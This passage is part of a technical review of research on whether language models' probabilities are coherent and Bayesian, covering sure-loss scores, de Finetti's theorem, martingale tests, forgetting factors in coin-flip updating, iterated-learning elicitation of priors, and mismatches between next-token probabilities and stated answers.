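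This suits forecasting because a forecaster's accuracy on next year's events can't be measured until next year, but its arbitrage score can be computed at once. Potash credits Paleka and colleagues (2025) with building arbitrage-based scores for language model forecasters. Li, He and Li report such a score, the sure loss, from an audit called Jevify that used 4,749 families of related questions. The sure loss was 0.081 for Jev and 0.141 to 0.205 for open language models without special training.

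The choice of scale affects which errors look serious. If a model gives both 1% and 2% for the same event, a trader can make only 0.01 on a bet that pays 1. If it gives 33% and 50%, the trader can make 0.17, although the two gaps are about the same size in log-odds. The log-odds scale may be the better guide for a rare disaster, since doubling its probability can double the money worth spending on prevention. Potash reports that his conclusions hold on either scale.

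### Which violations have shrunk

Cho and Koshiyama gave the same questions to models from 2024 and 2026, and the clearest improvement was in conjunction errors. Mistral Large, from 2024, made the error in 10% of comparisons, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, never made it. The test was small, but GPT-3's error on the Linda puzzle is also consistent with newer models making fewer of these errors. In the total-probability test, Opus 5.5 did much better than Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same company, but Potash did not test older models for comparison.

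Newer models are not reliably better on complementary events. Llama 3.3 70B, also from 2024, missed a sum of 100% by 13 points. GPT-5.4-mini missed by as much, while GPT-5.4 missed by 10 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 5. Model size affects these sums less than training does. Cho and Koshiyama found that small models' sums were about 3 percentage points higher than large models' on average, but Mistral's larger model did worse than its smaller one. They also found that post-training raised the sum in all four Llama models they tested, for example from 94% to 119% in the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It lowered the sum in all five Qwen models. This clearly improved the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose sum fell from 116% to 100%, but worsened the 1.7-billion-parameter version, whose sum was already too low and fell from 88% to 79%. Post-training can therefore improve or worsen this kind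 of coherence, probably by accident, since neither Llama's nor Qwen's developer is known to train for it.

In a further test, Cho and Koshiyama wrote short series of situations in which the evidence for an outcome got steadily stronger or weaker over four steps, and checked whether the model's probability moved in the right direction at each step. In English it moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. There was no sign of improvement with size, as the rate was 29% for both Haiku 4.5 and the much larger Opus 4.6. In Japanese the rate reached 47% for Gemini 3 Flash.

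They class these reversals as violations of the axioms, which is too strong, because the axioms don't determine whether a given fact makes an outcome more likely. A coherent agent could think that a student who has done extra practice questions is probably struggling. But reasons like this are unlikely to explain reversals in almost a third of the comparisons, and a reversal is a serious problem for anyone who wants to treat a stated probability as a belief that responds to evidence. Some of the reversals may be noise between nearly equal steps. Asking each question in several wordings, as Potash did, would show how many.

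## Whether next-token predictions behave like one Bayesian prior

A Bayesian agent updates by conditionalization, so all its later predictions follow from its prior. If a language model's next-token predictions followed from a prior in the same way, one could infer that prior from them without asking the model to state a probability.

Next-token predictions always behave, trivially, like one Bayesian prior over strings of text, because reading a prompt amounts to conditioning on a string. But a decision-maker needs a prior over hypotheses about the world, such as how strongly a coin favours heads. In 1929, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the conditions under which predictions amount to a prior over hypotheses.

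### De Finetti's theorem

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on its order, so that three heads followed by a tail is exactly as likely as a tail followed by three heads. De Finetti's theorem concerns sequences that could go on for ever. If an agent's predictions for such a sequence are exchangeable, they match those of an agent who assumes the coin has a fixed but unknown bias, holds a prior over that bias and updates it after each flip. For a particular sequence of $n$ flips with $k$ heads,

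$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k (1-\theta)^{n-k}\, \pi(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the bias and $\pi$ is the prior. The agent need never have thought about biases.

Take a uniform prior, which treats all biases from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The integral then equals $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, so any particular ordering of three heads and one tail has probability 6/120 = 1/20. Dividing the probability of the sequence with one more head by the probability of the sequence so far gives the prediction for the next flip:

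$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

After three heads in four flips this is 4/6, or 2/3.

The condition that the sequence could go on forever matters. Suppose a box holds one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and someone draws them one at a time. The orders heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But no prior over biases gives zero probability to both heads-heads and tails-tails.

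Ordinary prose isn't exchangeable because its meaning depends on word order, so the theorem is relevant to prompts that list examples in an arbitrary order. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats exchangeability as an assumption about how the examples are generated, not about the network that processes them. A transformer processes tokens in order, and its predictions can depend on that order. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) therefore applies the theorem to a transformer only if its predictions are exchangeable.

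### The martingale property

Checking every ordering of even twenty flips would mean checking about a million sequences. A consequence of exchangeability is much easier to test. Take the agent with the uniform prior who has seen three heads in four flips and gives 2/3 to heads. If the next flip is heads, the prediction rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, the prediction falls to 4/7. The agent expects heads with probability 2/3, so the average of the two is

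$$\frac{2}{3} \times \frac{5}{7} + \frac{1}{3} \times \frac{4}{7} = \frac{14}{21} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Evidence will move a Bayesian agent's prediction, but the agent expects the average change to be zero. Mathematicians call a sequence of such predictions a martingale.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) explains the property with a drug trial. A company plans to test a headache treatment on 100 patients and has results for 50. It uses a language model to simulate the other 50 and estimate how the trial will end. The order of the patients is arbitrary, so the forecast for a new patient should be the same on average whether the model makes it immediately or after simulating 49 others. If it isn't, the model's own guesses have shifted its average forecast, even though they contain no new information about the drug.

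A model that fails the martingale test assigns the tenth flip a different chance of heads from the fifth, based on the same observed flips, although the prompt describes one unchanging coin. Its predictions therefore don't come from a prior over fixed biases. This failure alone doesn't expose the model to a Dutch book, because its string probabilities still form a valid distribution. Passing the test doesn't prove that the predictions come from such a prior, because the martingale property is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient.

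### Why next-token training might produce a Bayesian predictor

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Xie and colleagues argued in 2021 that it is implicit Bayesian inference, which is plausible because of how log loss works. For example, a network could be trained on a huge collection of coin-flip records, each from a single coin, with the coins' biases spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of the records that begin with three heads and a tail, two-thirds continue with heads. Log loss is lowest when the prediction matches that share, so a perfectly trained network gives heads a probability of 2/3. An agent with a uniform prior would do the same, though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into the network. In real text, the hidden factor is something that holds a document together, such as its topic or format, and the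 examples in a prompt are evidence about it.

According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), the proof makes the strong assumptions of an ideal predictor and training documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a word at each step. The hidden factors must also be distinguishable and meet some regularity conditions. The result therefore doesn't show that a model responds to ordinary-language prompts by Bayesian inference. Real networks only approximate the ideal predictor, and they are trained least on unusual text such as a list of a hundred coin flips. Post-training then adjusts the weights for other purposes.

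Even where the argument works, the resulting prior is how often each kind of document appears in the training text, so it would include people's habit of starting with heads.

Networks trained on data that fit the assumptions come close to Bayesian prediction. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), models trained on mixtures of tasks behaved like a weighted average of Bayesian predictors, with weights that followed the evidence. *Position* (2025) examined prior-fitted networks, which are trained on data simulated from a chosen prior. The networks' predictions became slightly more certain, on average, over the first few simulated steps, which violates the martingale property, and then stabilized. These results don't establish whether general-purpose language models do as well.

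### Testing the martingale property

Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4. In their coin experiment, the prompt listed 50 results from a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. The model then generated further flips one at a time, with its own earlier flips included in the input. The researchers repeated this many times and checked whether the average prediction stayed constant. For comparison, they ran a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior through the same procedure and recorded the range that contained 95% of its results.

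When the models generated 25 flips, most results fell within that range, with GPT-4 the main exception. When they generated 100 flips, more results fell outside it. The failures were clearer on other data. Given 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on −1, every model except GPT-3.5 violated the property within 50 simulated draws. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on text descriptions of whether patients had a symptom and a disease.

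Some of the drift on long paths may come from small errors that accumulate. Falck and colleagues point out that a model with a small chance $p$ of going astray at each step has a $1 - (1-p)^m$ chance of doing so at some point in $m$ steps. With $p$ at 1%, that is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. A model could therefore be close to Bayesian at every step and still fail over 100 steps. Accumulation doesn't explain the failures on short paths, and the drift is still a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a hundred patients.

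They also tested whether a model's uncertainty shrinks as a Bayesian agent's would. After four times as many flips, a Bayesian agent should be about half as uncertain about the coin's bias. They estimated a model's uncertainty by how much the share of heads differed between its simulated continuations. This spread shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than for a Bayesian agent, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips. Mistral 7B and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which the paper lists as 170B, came closer to the Bayesian agent.

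Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the test to ordinary questions. They told Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single reply, so that each answer was conditional on the previous ones. The probabilities of the options drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with five answers the model had given in separate runs removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues regard the level where the probabilities settle as the model's true belief, which it does not reach immediately.

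Their accuracy figures make that hard to accept. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the most likely option was right 78.0% of the time when the model answered directly. The distribution that emerged from repeated answers was right only 50.0% of the time without the five starting answers, and 78.0% with them. A model that conditions on its own answers might reach a stable distribution by copying the pattern already in its context, which wouldn't make that distribution a better measure of its credence. Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as only a necessary condition for a Bayesian interpretation, and calibration didn't steadily improve as they enforced it.

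### Updating on coin flips

Gupta and colleagues tracked how models' predictions of coin flips changed with evidence. The models' token probabilities initially favoured heads. When the prompt listed flips from a biased coin, three flips were enough to move the predictions noticeably closer to the true bias. The gap kept shrinking as the list grew, but some of it remained after a hundred flips. In the Pythia family, which ranges from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models were no better at this, and the largest was often worse.

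To see how the models weighed old evidence against new, the researchers used 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin with a 75% chance of heads and the rest from one with a 25% chance. A Bayesian agent with a prior over fixed biases counts all the flips equally. It keeps a running count of heads, $\alpha$, and of tails, $\beta$, and predicts heads with probability $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The models switched to the second coin faster than that. Gupta and colleagues got a much better fit by multiplying both counts by a forgetting factor $\gamma$ before adding each new flip:

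$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the flip landed that way and 0 if not. With $\gamma = 1$, all flips count equally. With a smaller $\gamma$, the total weight of the flips approaches $1/(1-\gamma)$ as the list grows, which gives a sense of how much evidence each model could use at once.

| Model | Best-fitting γ | Maximum weight, in flips |
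|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount, and they attribute most of the departures from the ideal to the models' poor starting points. But the discount is more than slight for half the models in the table. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's discount factor and a uniform prior, which is equivalent to starting with one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, the predicted probability of heads is 0.44 after three heads and then a tail, but 0.92 after a tail and then three heads. With the base model's factor, the two figures are 0.65 and 0.72. An agent with a uniform prior over fixed biases would give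 2/3 both times. Instruction tuning made the Llama and Gemma models discount earlier flips more but made the Mistral model discount them less, so these three pairs of models don't show a general effect.

The martingale test can't detect forgetting of this kind. Suppose the current prediction is $p$ and the two counts sum to $S$. The average of the next prediction is

$$\frac{\gamma S p + p}{\gamma S + 1} = p$$

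whatever the value of $\gamma$. A model can therefore pass the test perfectly while it ignores almost everything but the last two flips.

Forgetting can be reasonable, because an agent that thinks someone might swap the coin should give recent flips more weight. In this experiment, someone did swap it. Such an agent is still Bayesian, but its hypotheses include changes in the coin's bias, so its predictions aren't exchangeable and de Finetti's theorem doesn't supply a prior over fixed biases. We can't tell from the fitted $\gamma$ whether a model allows for a swap or merely loses track of earlier flips.

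*BayesBench* (2026) showed models 100 flips of one coin, one per conversation turn, and asked them to predict each next flip. The predictions usually moved in the right direction, but small models stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1, whereas a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have remained much less certain. These errors are harder to reconcile with the view that models update correctly from a bad prior, because the prior matters less as flips accumulate.

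### How much the violations cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers aren't exact Bayesian predictors of exchangeable data, since reordering the examples changes the predictions. Instead of treating any violation as a refutation, they propose measuring how much log loss it adds, in bits, compared with a Bayesian agent who sees the same data. For a coin, after 256 flips, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters lost 0.020 bits more per flip than the Bayesian agent, and the 14-billion version lost 0.011 more. These differences are small, since any predictor loses at least one bit per flip on average when the coin is fair. Before calculating the losses, they mixed 1% of a uniform guess into the models' predictions, which protects against huge losses from a confident mistake.

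They also prove that the expected excess loss from reading the examples in one arbitrary order equals the excess loss of the prediction averaged over all orders, plus an amount that is zero only if order makes no difference. Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 2/3 and a model gives 0.77 for one order of the examples and 0.57 for another. The two excess losses are 0.040 and 0.028 bits, or 0.034 on average, although the predictions are 20 percentage points apart. Nearly all of this average loss comes from the order, because the average prediction of 0.67 is very close to the Bayesian one.

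Log loss thus penalizes errors near the middle of the scale only lightly. Someone who only needs good forecasts of the next item can reasonably accept 0.034 bits, but the model's credence remains unclear, because it could be 0.77 or 0.57 depending only on the order of a list.

A small loss after 256 flips is weak evidence about a prior, because by then the prior barely affects the predictions. After 192 heads in 256 flips, an agent with a uniform prior predicts heads with probability 193/258 = 0.748, while the observed frequency is 0.750. Chlon and colleagues address this by comparing their models with frequency counting on shorter sequences. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian agent's, by the widest margin on short sequences, where the plain frequency gives zero probability to any outcome that hasn't yet occurred. This shows that the models leave room for unseen outcomes,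 but not that they do so by the same amount in every context, as a single prior would require.

### Sampling a prior by iterated learning

Psychologists developed another way to estimate a prior, without using token probabilities. They give a person some data, ask for a guess, generate new data from the guess, and repeat. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied this to GPT-4. For example, they told the model that a man was 40 and asked how long he would live. If the answer was 80, they picked a new age at random between 1 and 80, asked again in a fresh prompt, and continued for twelve rounds. They ran 100 of these chains for each quantity at temperature 1.

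If the learner is Bayesian, the guesses end up distributed according to its prior. Suppose a learner knows that a coin's bias is either 0.8 or 0.2 and has a prior of 0.1 for the 0.8. In each round it sees one flip, updates, and picks a bias at random according to its updated credences. The experimenter then flips a coin with the chosen bias and starts again from the original prior. After heads, the learner picks 0.8 with probability

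$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.31$$

and after tails with probability 0.03. If a chain starts at 0.8, the chance that the learner picks 0.8 is 0.25 after one round, 0.13 after two and 0.10 after three. If it starts at 0.2, the chances are 0.08 and 0.10. Both settle at the prior.

The reason is that the procedure is a Gibbs sampler, which draws from a joint distribution by resampling one variable at a time given the other, in this case the hypothesis and the data. If the hypothesis already follows the prior, then data generated from it have the probabilities that the learner assigns to them, and a hypothesis that the learner samples in response follows the prior again. Under mild conditions, any other starting distribution of hypotheses converges to the prior.

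For GPT-4, the procedure gave distributions of lifespans, film earnings, baking times and other everyday quantities whose peaks matched those of human participants' distributions. GPT-4 was more accurate than people about the reigns of the Pharaohs, which people tend to overestimate. For coins, the distribution was U-shaped, with most of its weight near 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths also applied the method to events that GPT-4 tended to avoid predicting directly. The median dates were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

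They checked one of these priors against other behaviour by asking GPT-4 to judge how strongly a protein affects a gene. A Bayesian model with the recovered prior matched the judgments slightly better than one with a uniform prior on three of four measures. For proteins that switch a gene on, the correlation was 0.86 with the recovered prior and 0.85 with the uniform prior.

#### When the learner isn't Bayesian

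Reading GPT-4's U-shaped distribution as its prior assumes that GPT-4 samples its answers from a posterior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) describes a learner with no prior that produces the same U shape. This learner repeats the frequency it sees, so after 3 heads in 10 flips it predicts 30 in 100. The experimenter then flips a coin with a bias of 0.3 ten times, and the learner's next prediction sets the bias for the following round. The number of heads might go from 3 to 4, then 6, then 5, until it reaches 0 or 10 and stays there, since a learner who has seen no heads predicts none. Every chain ends at 0 or 10, and the share that end at 10 equals the average starting frequency. GPT-4's U shape could therefore mean either that it expects coins to be extremely biased or that it repeats the frequencies it sees.

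Cui and Yu test this by varying where the chains start. A Bayesian learner's chains converge on one distribution from any starting point, while the final distribution for a learner that repeats observed frequencies depends on where its chains began. On coins, GPT-4o mini behaved like the second kind of learner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B converged regardless of the start, the two Claude models on a distribution peaked around 0.5 and Llama on low values. GPT-4o always ended at a bias of 1. Cui and Yu attribute this to its tendency to avoid predicting zero heads, which meant that chains could get stuck only at the top end. On lifespans, every model converged.

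A chain that converges doesn't prove that the learner is Bayesian. A model that answered 50 to every question would converge immediately from any starting point. A Bayesian learner's chain also doesn't always give the prior, because the learner might report its best estimate instead of sampling one. With a uniform prior and ten flips per round, a learner who reports the posterior average produces guesses with a long-run standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the prior, so the chain would make the learner look more confident that coins are roughly fair than it is.

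Iterated learning recovers the learner's prior only if the experimenter also generates the data as the learner expects. *PriorProbe* (2026) raises this as a weakness of the method in studies of people. In the example with two biases, if the learner still thinks the coin lands heads 80% or 20% of the time but the experimenter flips coins that land heads 60% or 40% of the time, the chain settles at 0.15 instead of 0.10. Zhu and Griffiths told GPT-4 when human-level AI arrived and asked when superhuman AI would follow. They then drew the next date for human-level AI uniformly between 2024 and GPT-4's answer. If GPT-4 answered as though superhuman AI would follow soon after human-level AI, the median of 2042 mixes its prior with the experimenters' assumption.

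*Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) provides better support for the method. Its chains started from nine evenly spaced values and converged, according to a standard comparison of the variation within and between chains. The resulting prior was better than either a uniform prior or one based on human players at predicting how much the models themselves returned to a partner who trusted them with money. A distribution that predicts behaviour in a related task is at least a useful summary, whether or not the model applies Bayes' rule.

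### Why predictions don't fix a unique prior

Even if a model's predictions were exactly exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem would guarantee a unique prior over biases only given the predictions for an infinite sequence, and researchers have finitely many.

A single prediction gives the mean of a model's prior but not its strength. A model that puts 0.6 on heads could have a prior equivalent to having seen 6 heads and 4 tails, or 60 heads and 40 tails. After one more head, the first prior gives 0.64 and the second 0.60. Falck and colleagues make the same point, which also applies to the models Gupta and colleagues studied. Those models' initial preference for heads could be firm or easily reversed.

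More predictions narrow down the possible priors but don't identify a single one. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) tests transformers on coins from two sources, one with biases spread uniformly and one with half its coins at 0.2 and half at 0.8. After one head, a Bayesian agent gives the next flip a 0.667 probability of heads for the first source and 0.68 for the second. If the second source's biases were 0.211 and 0.789 instead, the agent's first three predictions would be the same for both sources.

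| Flips so far | Uniform prior | Half on 0.211, half on 0.789 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Heads | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Two heads | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Three heads | 0.800 | 0.778 |
| Three heads and a tail | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| Ten heads | 0.917 | 0.789 |

The two agents assign the same probability to every possible result of the first two flips, not only to runs of heads. Predictions for sequences of up to $n$ flips depend only on the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^n$ under the prior, and very different priors can have the same averages. Here one agent thinks the coin could be fair, while the other is certain it isn't.

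One can estimate a model's prior by having it generate long sequences and treating the share of heads in each as one draw from that prior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) applies this method to a two-layer transformer trained on coins with uniformly distributed biases. It generates 1,000 continuations of 450 flips each and compares the resulting distribution with the exact prior and posterior. The method suits a small network trained for the purpose, but Falck and colleagues found that general-purpose models drift most over long sequences, where forgetting also does the most damage. A model with a maximum weight of two flips never settles on a long-run prediction, so its predictions have no limit to treat as a bias.

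In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) fit a Bayesian model to a language model's token probabilities. They interpret the fitted prior as a summary of the language model's preferences, without claiming that it has a prior. In one experiment, they showed language models random strings of letters and asked how many places a cipher had shifted the alphabet. A random string is no evidence for any shift, so the answers should reflect only the prior. Each of three small models strongly preferred some shifts, and the preferred shifts differed between models.

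With no evidence in the prompts, fitting a prior amounts to averaging the log-ratios of the language model's token probabilities and pulling the result slightly towards uniform. This would produce a prior for any language model, Bayesian or not, and the narrow error margins mean only that the average is stable. When the prompts do contain evidence, the researchers must specify how much, because their Bayesian model adds it to the prior's log-odds and the token probabilities depend only on the sum. Log-odds of 1.0 for one answer over another could come entirely from the prior, or 0.6 from the prior and 0.4 from the prompt.

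Even an endless sequence of predictions doesn't determine every credence in a prior. Suppose a coin could have a 70% chance of heads either because it is bent or because its thrower is skilled. The predictions fix the total credence in a 70% chance of heads, but not how that credence divides between the two explanations. Someone deciding whether to replace the coin or the thrower needs to know the division, and can't get it from predictions of further flips by the same thrower.

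## What happens when the same question is asked both ways

A researcher can find out how likely a model thinks a coin is to land heads by reading the probability of "heads" from its next-token distribution, or by asking it for the probability. Several groups have tried both methods on the same models and often got different numbers, so researchers can't treat the methods as interchangeable. Sometimes one of the numbers is wrong, and sometimes the two methods measure different things.

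### Questions about strings

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) makes this comparison on questions about language. For example, a researcher can give a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and read the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The researcher can also quote the same words inside a question, ask which word is most likely to come next, and read the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the reply. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times.

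Hu and Levy tested six models, from a version of Google's Flan-T5 with 80 million parameters to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on four tasks. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose between two endings (such as "arrow" or "interview" for "The archer released the"), judged whether a single sentence was good English, and picked the better of two sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For each task, they compared the probabilities the models assigned to the strings with the models' answers to three differently worded questions about them.

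The string probabilities usually gave the right answer at least as often as asking the model directly did. The correlation between the two methods was strongest when the question was closest to plain next-word prediction, and it weakened as the prompt put more text between the sentence and the answer.

Hu and Levy conclude that a model's wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't show that it lacks the grammatical knowledge. They suggest using the distinction linguists make between competence, a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. In a language model, the string probabilities would be the competence and the answers to questions would be the performance. They also report the linguist Roni Katzir's objection that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because a model, unlike a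 person, can't use more time to recover from a slip. Written reasoning weakens that objection, since it gives a model more computation before it answers, and Hu and Levy note that it can correct errors.

The case for treating string probabilities as the truth is strongest in the word-prediction task, because the question is about those probabilities. The network contains no comparable standard for judging an answer about rain.

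### Whether a model can report its own probabilities

The disagreement might be a matter of skill, which later models could have acquired. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. For a pair of sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, they measured a model's preference in two ways:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2), \qquad \Delta_{\text{meta}} = \log P(\text{"1"}) - \log P(\text{"2"})$$

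The second preference comes from prompting the model to choose the better of the two sentences, numbered 1 and 2. It is averaged over both orders to cancel any bias toward choosing the first.

Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they often erred on different pairs. Song and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement one would expect by chance:

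$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the chance rate. If two unrelated methods are each right on 90% of pairs, they will agree on 82% of pairs by chance. Observed agreement of 86.5% would then give a kappa of 0.045/0.18 = 0.25, about the value Song and colleagues found. Unlike Hu and Levy, they found that the question-based method was more accurate than string probabilities for models with 70 billion parameters or more, though less accurate for smaller ones.

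They then tested whether a model has privileged access to its own probabilities. If it does, its answers should predict its own string preferences better than they predict those of a very similar model. The models included versions of OLMo that differ only in the random seed used for training. One model's answers predicted another's string preferences better the more alike the two models were, but a model had no extra advantage in predicting its own. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result. It included nonsense sentences and random word sequences, where no right answer could make the models' outputs agree.

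The comparison between OLMo versions is a weak test because their string preferences were almost identical. A model with perfect access to its own probabilities would have predicted the other version's preferences nearly as well as its own. The comparisons with less similar models avoid this problem, and in those, too, a model predicted its own preferences no better than the general relationship between model similarity and prediction accuracy would suggest. Song and colleagues say that larger closed models might behave differently.

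Some training can produce a kind of self-knowledge. Song and colleagues describe *Looking Inward* (2024) as showing that models fine-tuned to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character, did so better than other models fine-tuned on the same facts. They suspect that differences between the models explain part of the advantage. *Looking Inward* also reports that, for some features of long replies, the models did no better than guessing the most common behaviour, and that they had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them. There is therefore no good evidence that a model without such training reads its stated probabilities from its next-token distribution. The experiments on Gemma, where the answer's log-probability explained little of the stated confidence, also support this conclusion.

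### Dice and coins

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) tests models on random events with known probabilities. The current version covers ten open-weight models, some from 2025. The researchers wrote about 1,300 scenarios and put each to the models in two forms. For one die, the multiple-choice form asks for the probability that it lands on face 1 and offers five fractions. The completion form gives the same description and ends with "The die lands on face number" for the model to continue. The researchers took the probabilities the model assigned to the possible faces and rescaled them to sum to 1.

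A completion counted as correct if the most likely outcome had the highest token probability. This is a lenient standard, since a model could meet it with probabilities far from the true ones. In simple coin scenarios, the models met it in most cases and almost always answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the text also mentioned the result of an earlier flip, the completions became much less accurate, but most models still did well on the multiple-choice questions.

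Partial information had a similar effect. With two ordinary dice, the most likely total is 7, with probability 6/36. If the text includes a hint that the total is greater than 7, only 15 of the 36 combinations remain, and the most likely total is 8, with probability 5/15. When such hints left only one possible outcome, every model gave it the highest probability. When several outcomes remained, the models often favoured an unlikely one, though they usually answered the corresponding multiple-choice question correctly.

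Mentioning an earlier roll, which should make no difference, also distorted the predictions. For one roll of a fair six-sided die, Llama 3.3 70B gave each face a probability close to 1/6. When the researchers added a sentence reporting the result of a first roll and asked for the second, the model's probabilities shifted towards either repeating the first result or avoiding it, depending on what that result was. The other models showed similar patterns.

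Someone who didn't know whether a die was loaded would be right, after seeing one roll, to think a repeat slightly more likely than any other face. That reasoning doesn't apply here, because the text states that every face is equally likely. But people who make up a series of rolls may avoid repeats, just as they tend to start a made-up series of coin flips with heads, and a language model may have learned this habit.

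#### The order of the options

Mondal and colleagues also told ten models that a person was choosing at random among options labelled A, B and so on, and that all options were equally likely. All ten gave "A" more than an equal share. The table shows the results for five of them.

| Model | Two options | Four options | Six options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
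| Phi-4 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Mistral Large | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Correct probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

These figures can't separate a preference for the first option from a preference for the letter A. Another scenario tests position separately from the label by offering "Left" and "Right" in both orders. Llama 3.3 70B slightly preferred whichever came first. Mistral Small preferred "Left" in either position, but preferred the first option when the labels were "Heads" and "Tails". Both the position and the meaning of a label can therefore change its probability, even when the text has fixed the chances.

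The models gave little probability to words outside the listed outcomes. On the dice scenarios, the average was at most 2%. The highest average was 25%, for Mistral Small on questions about illness, where it gave probability to formatting the answer in bold.

### The diagnosis of Sam

The contrast was most striking for the questions about illness. One prompt describes a hospital where 18% of the staff work in surgical wards and gives the prevalence of three conditions inside and outside those wards. Sam works at the hospital, but the prompt doesn't specify the ward. Sam's chance of each condition is therefore a weighted average of the two prevalences. For anxiety, this is 0.18 × 13% + 0.82 × 10% = 10.5%.

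| Condition | Surgical wards | Other wards | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 8% | 16% | 14.6% |
| Anxiety | 13% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Depression | 7% | 5% | 5.4% |

In the multiple-choice form, Mondal and colleagues asked for the probability that Sam suffers from anxiety. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct option, 11%, with probability 99.96%. In the completion form, they gave the model the start of a reply saying that Sam was "most likely to suffer from". The model put 99.08% on "anxiety" and less than 1% on burnout and depression together, although burnout is the most likely of the three. To justify this answer, it calculated all three weighted averages correctly, but then wrote that anxiety had the highest rate, at 10.54%.

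In the completion, the model has to name the most likely illness, and only one answer is right, so the gap between 99% and 10.5% doesn't show that the model is wildly overconfident that Sam is anxious. A model that knew the three averages exactly would put 100% on "burnout" while giving Sam only a 14.6% chance of having it. The model's mistake was to choose the wrong illness. Mondal and colleagues suggest that a next-token probability "could be interpreted as a credence". In this example, the 99.08% could at most be a credence that anxiety is the most likely of the three conditions, not that Sam has it. The 99.96% is the probability of choosing the option "11%", so it isn't a credence about Sam's health either.

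The two forms also differ in difficulty. The options for anxiety were 11%, 10%, 63%, 13% and 72%. A weighted average of 13% and 10% must lie between them, and 11% is the only option that does, so the 18% isn't needed to find the answer. Another question in the paper, about a worker called Jean, has the same flaw. Its correct answer, 9%, is the only option between the two rates in the text, 8% and 13%. The completion, however, requires the model to work out three weighted averages and compare them before it writes a word.

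The model may have taken a shortcut here too. It justified "anxiety" by citing the 13% rate in surgical wards, the highest figure in the first list. A fairer comparison would use a multiple-choice question about which is most likely: burnout, anxiety or depression. If the model still chose burnout there and "anxiety" in the completion, the form of the question would explain the difference.

The dice and coin pairs avoid part of this problem because the completion only has to be an outcome, not the most likely one. If the text accurately records a roll, each face's token probability should equal its chance of being rolled.

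### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

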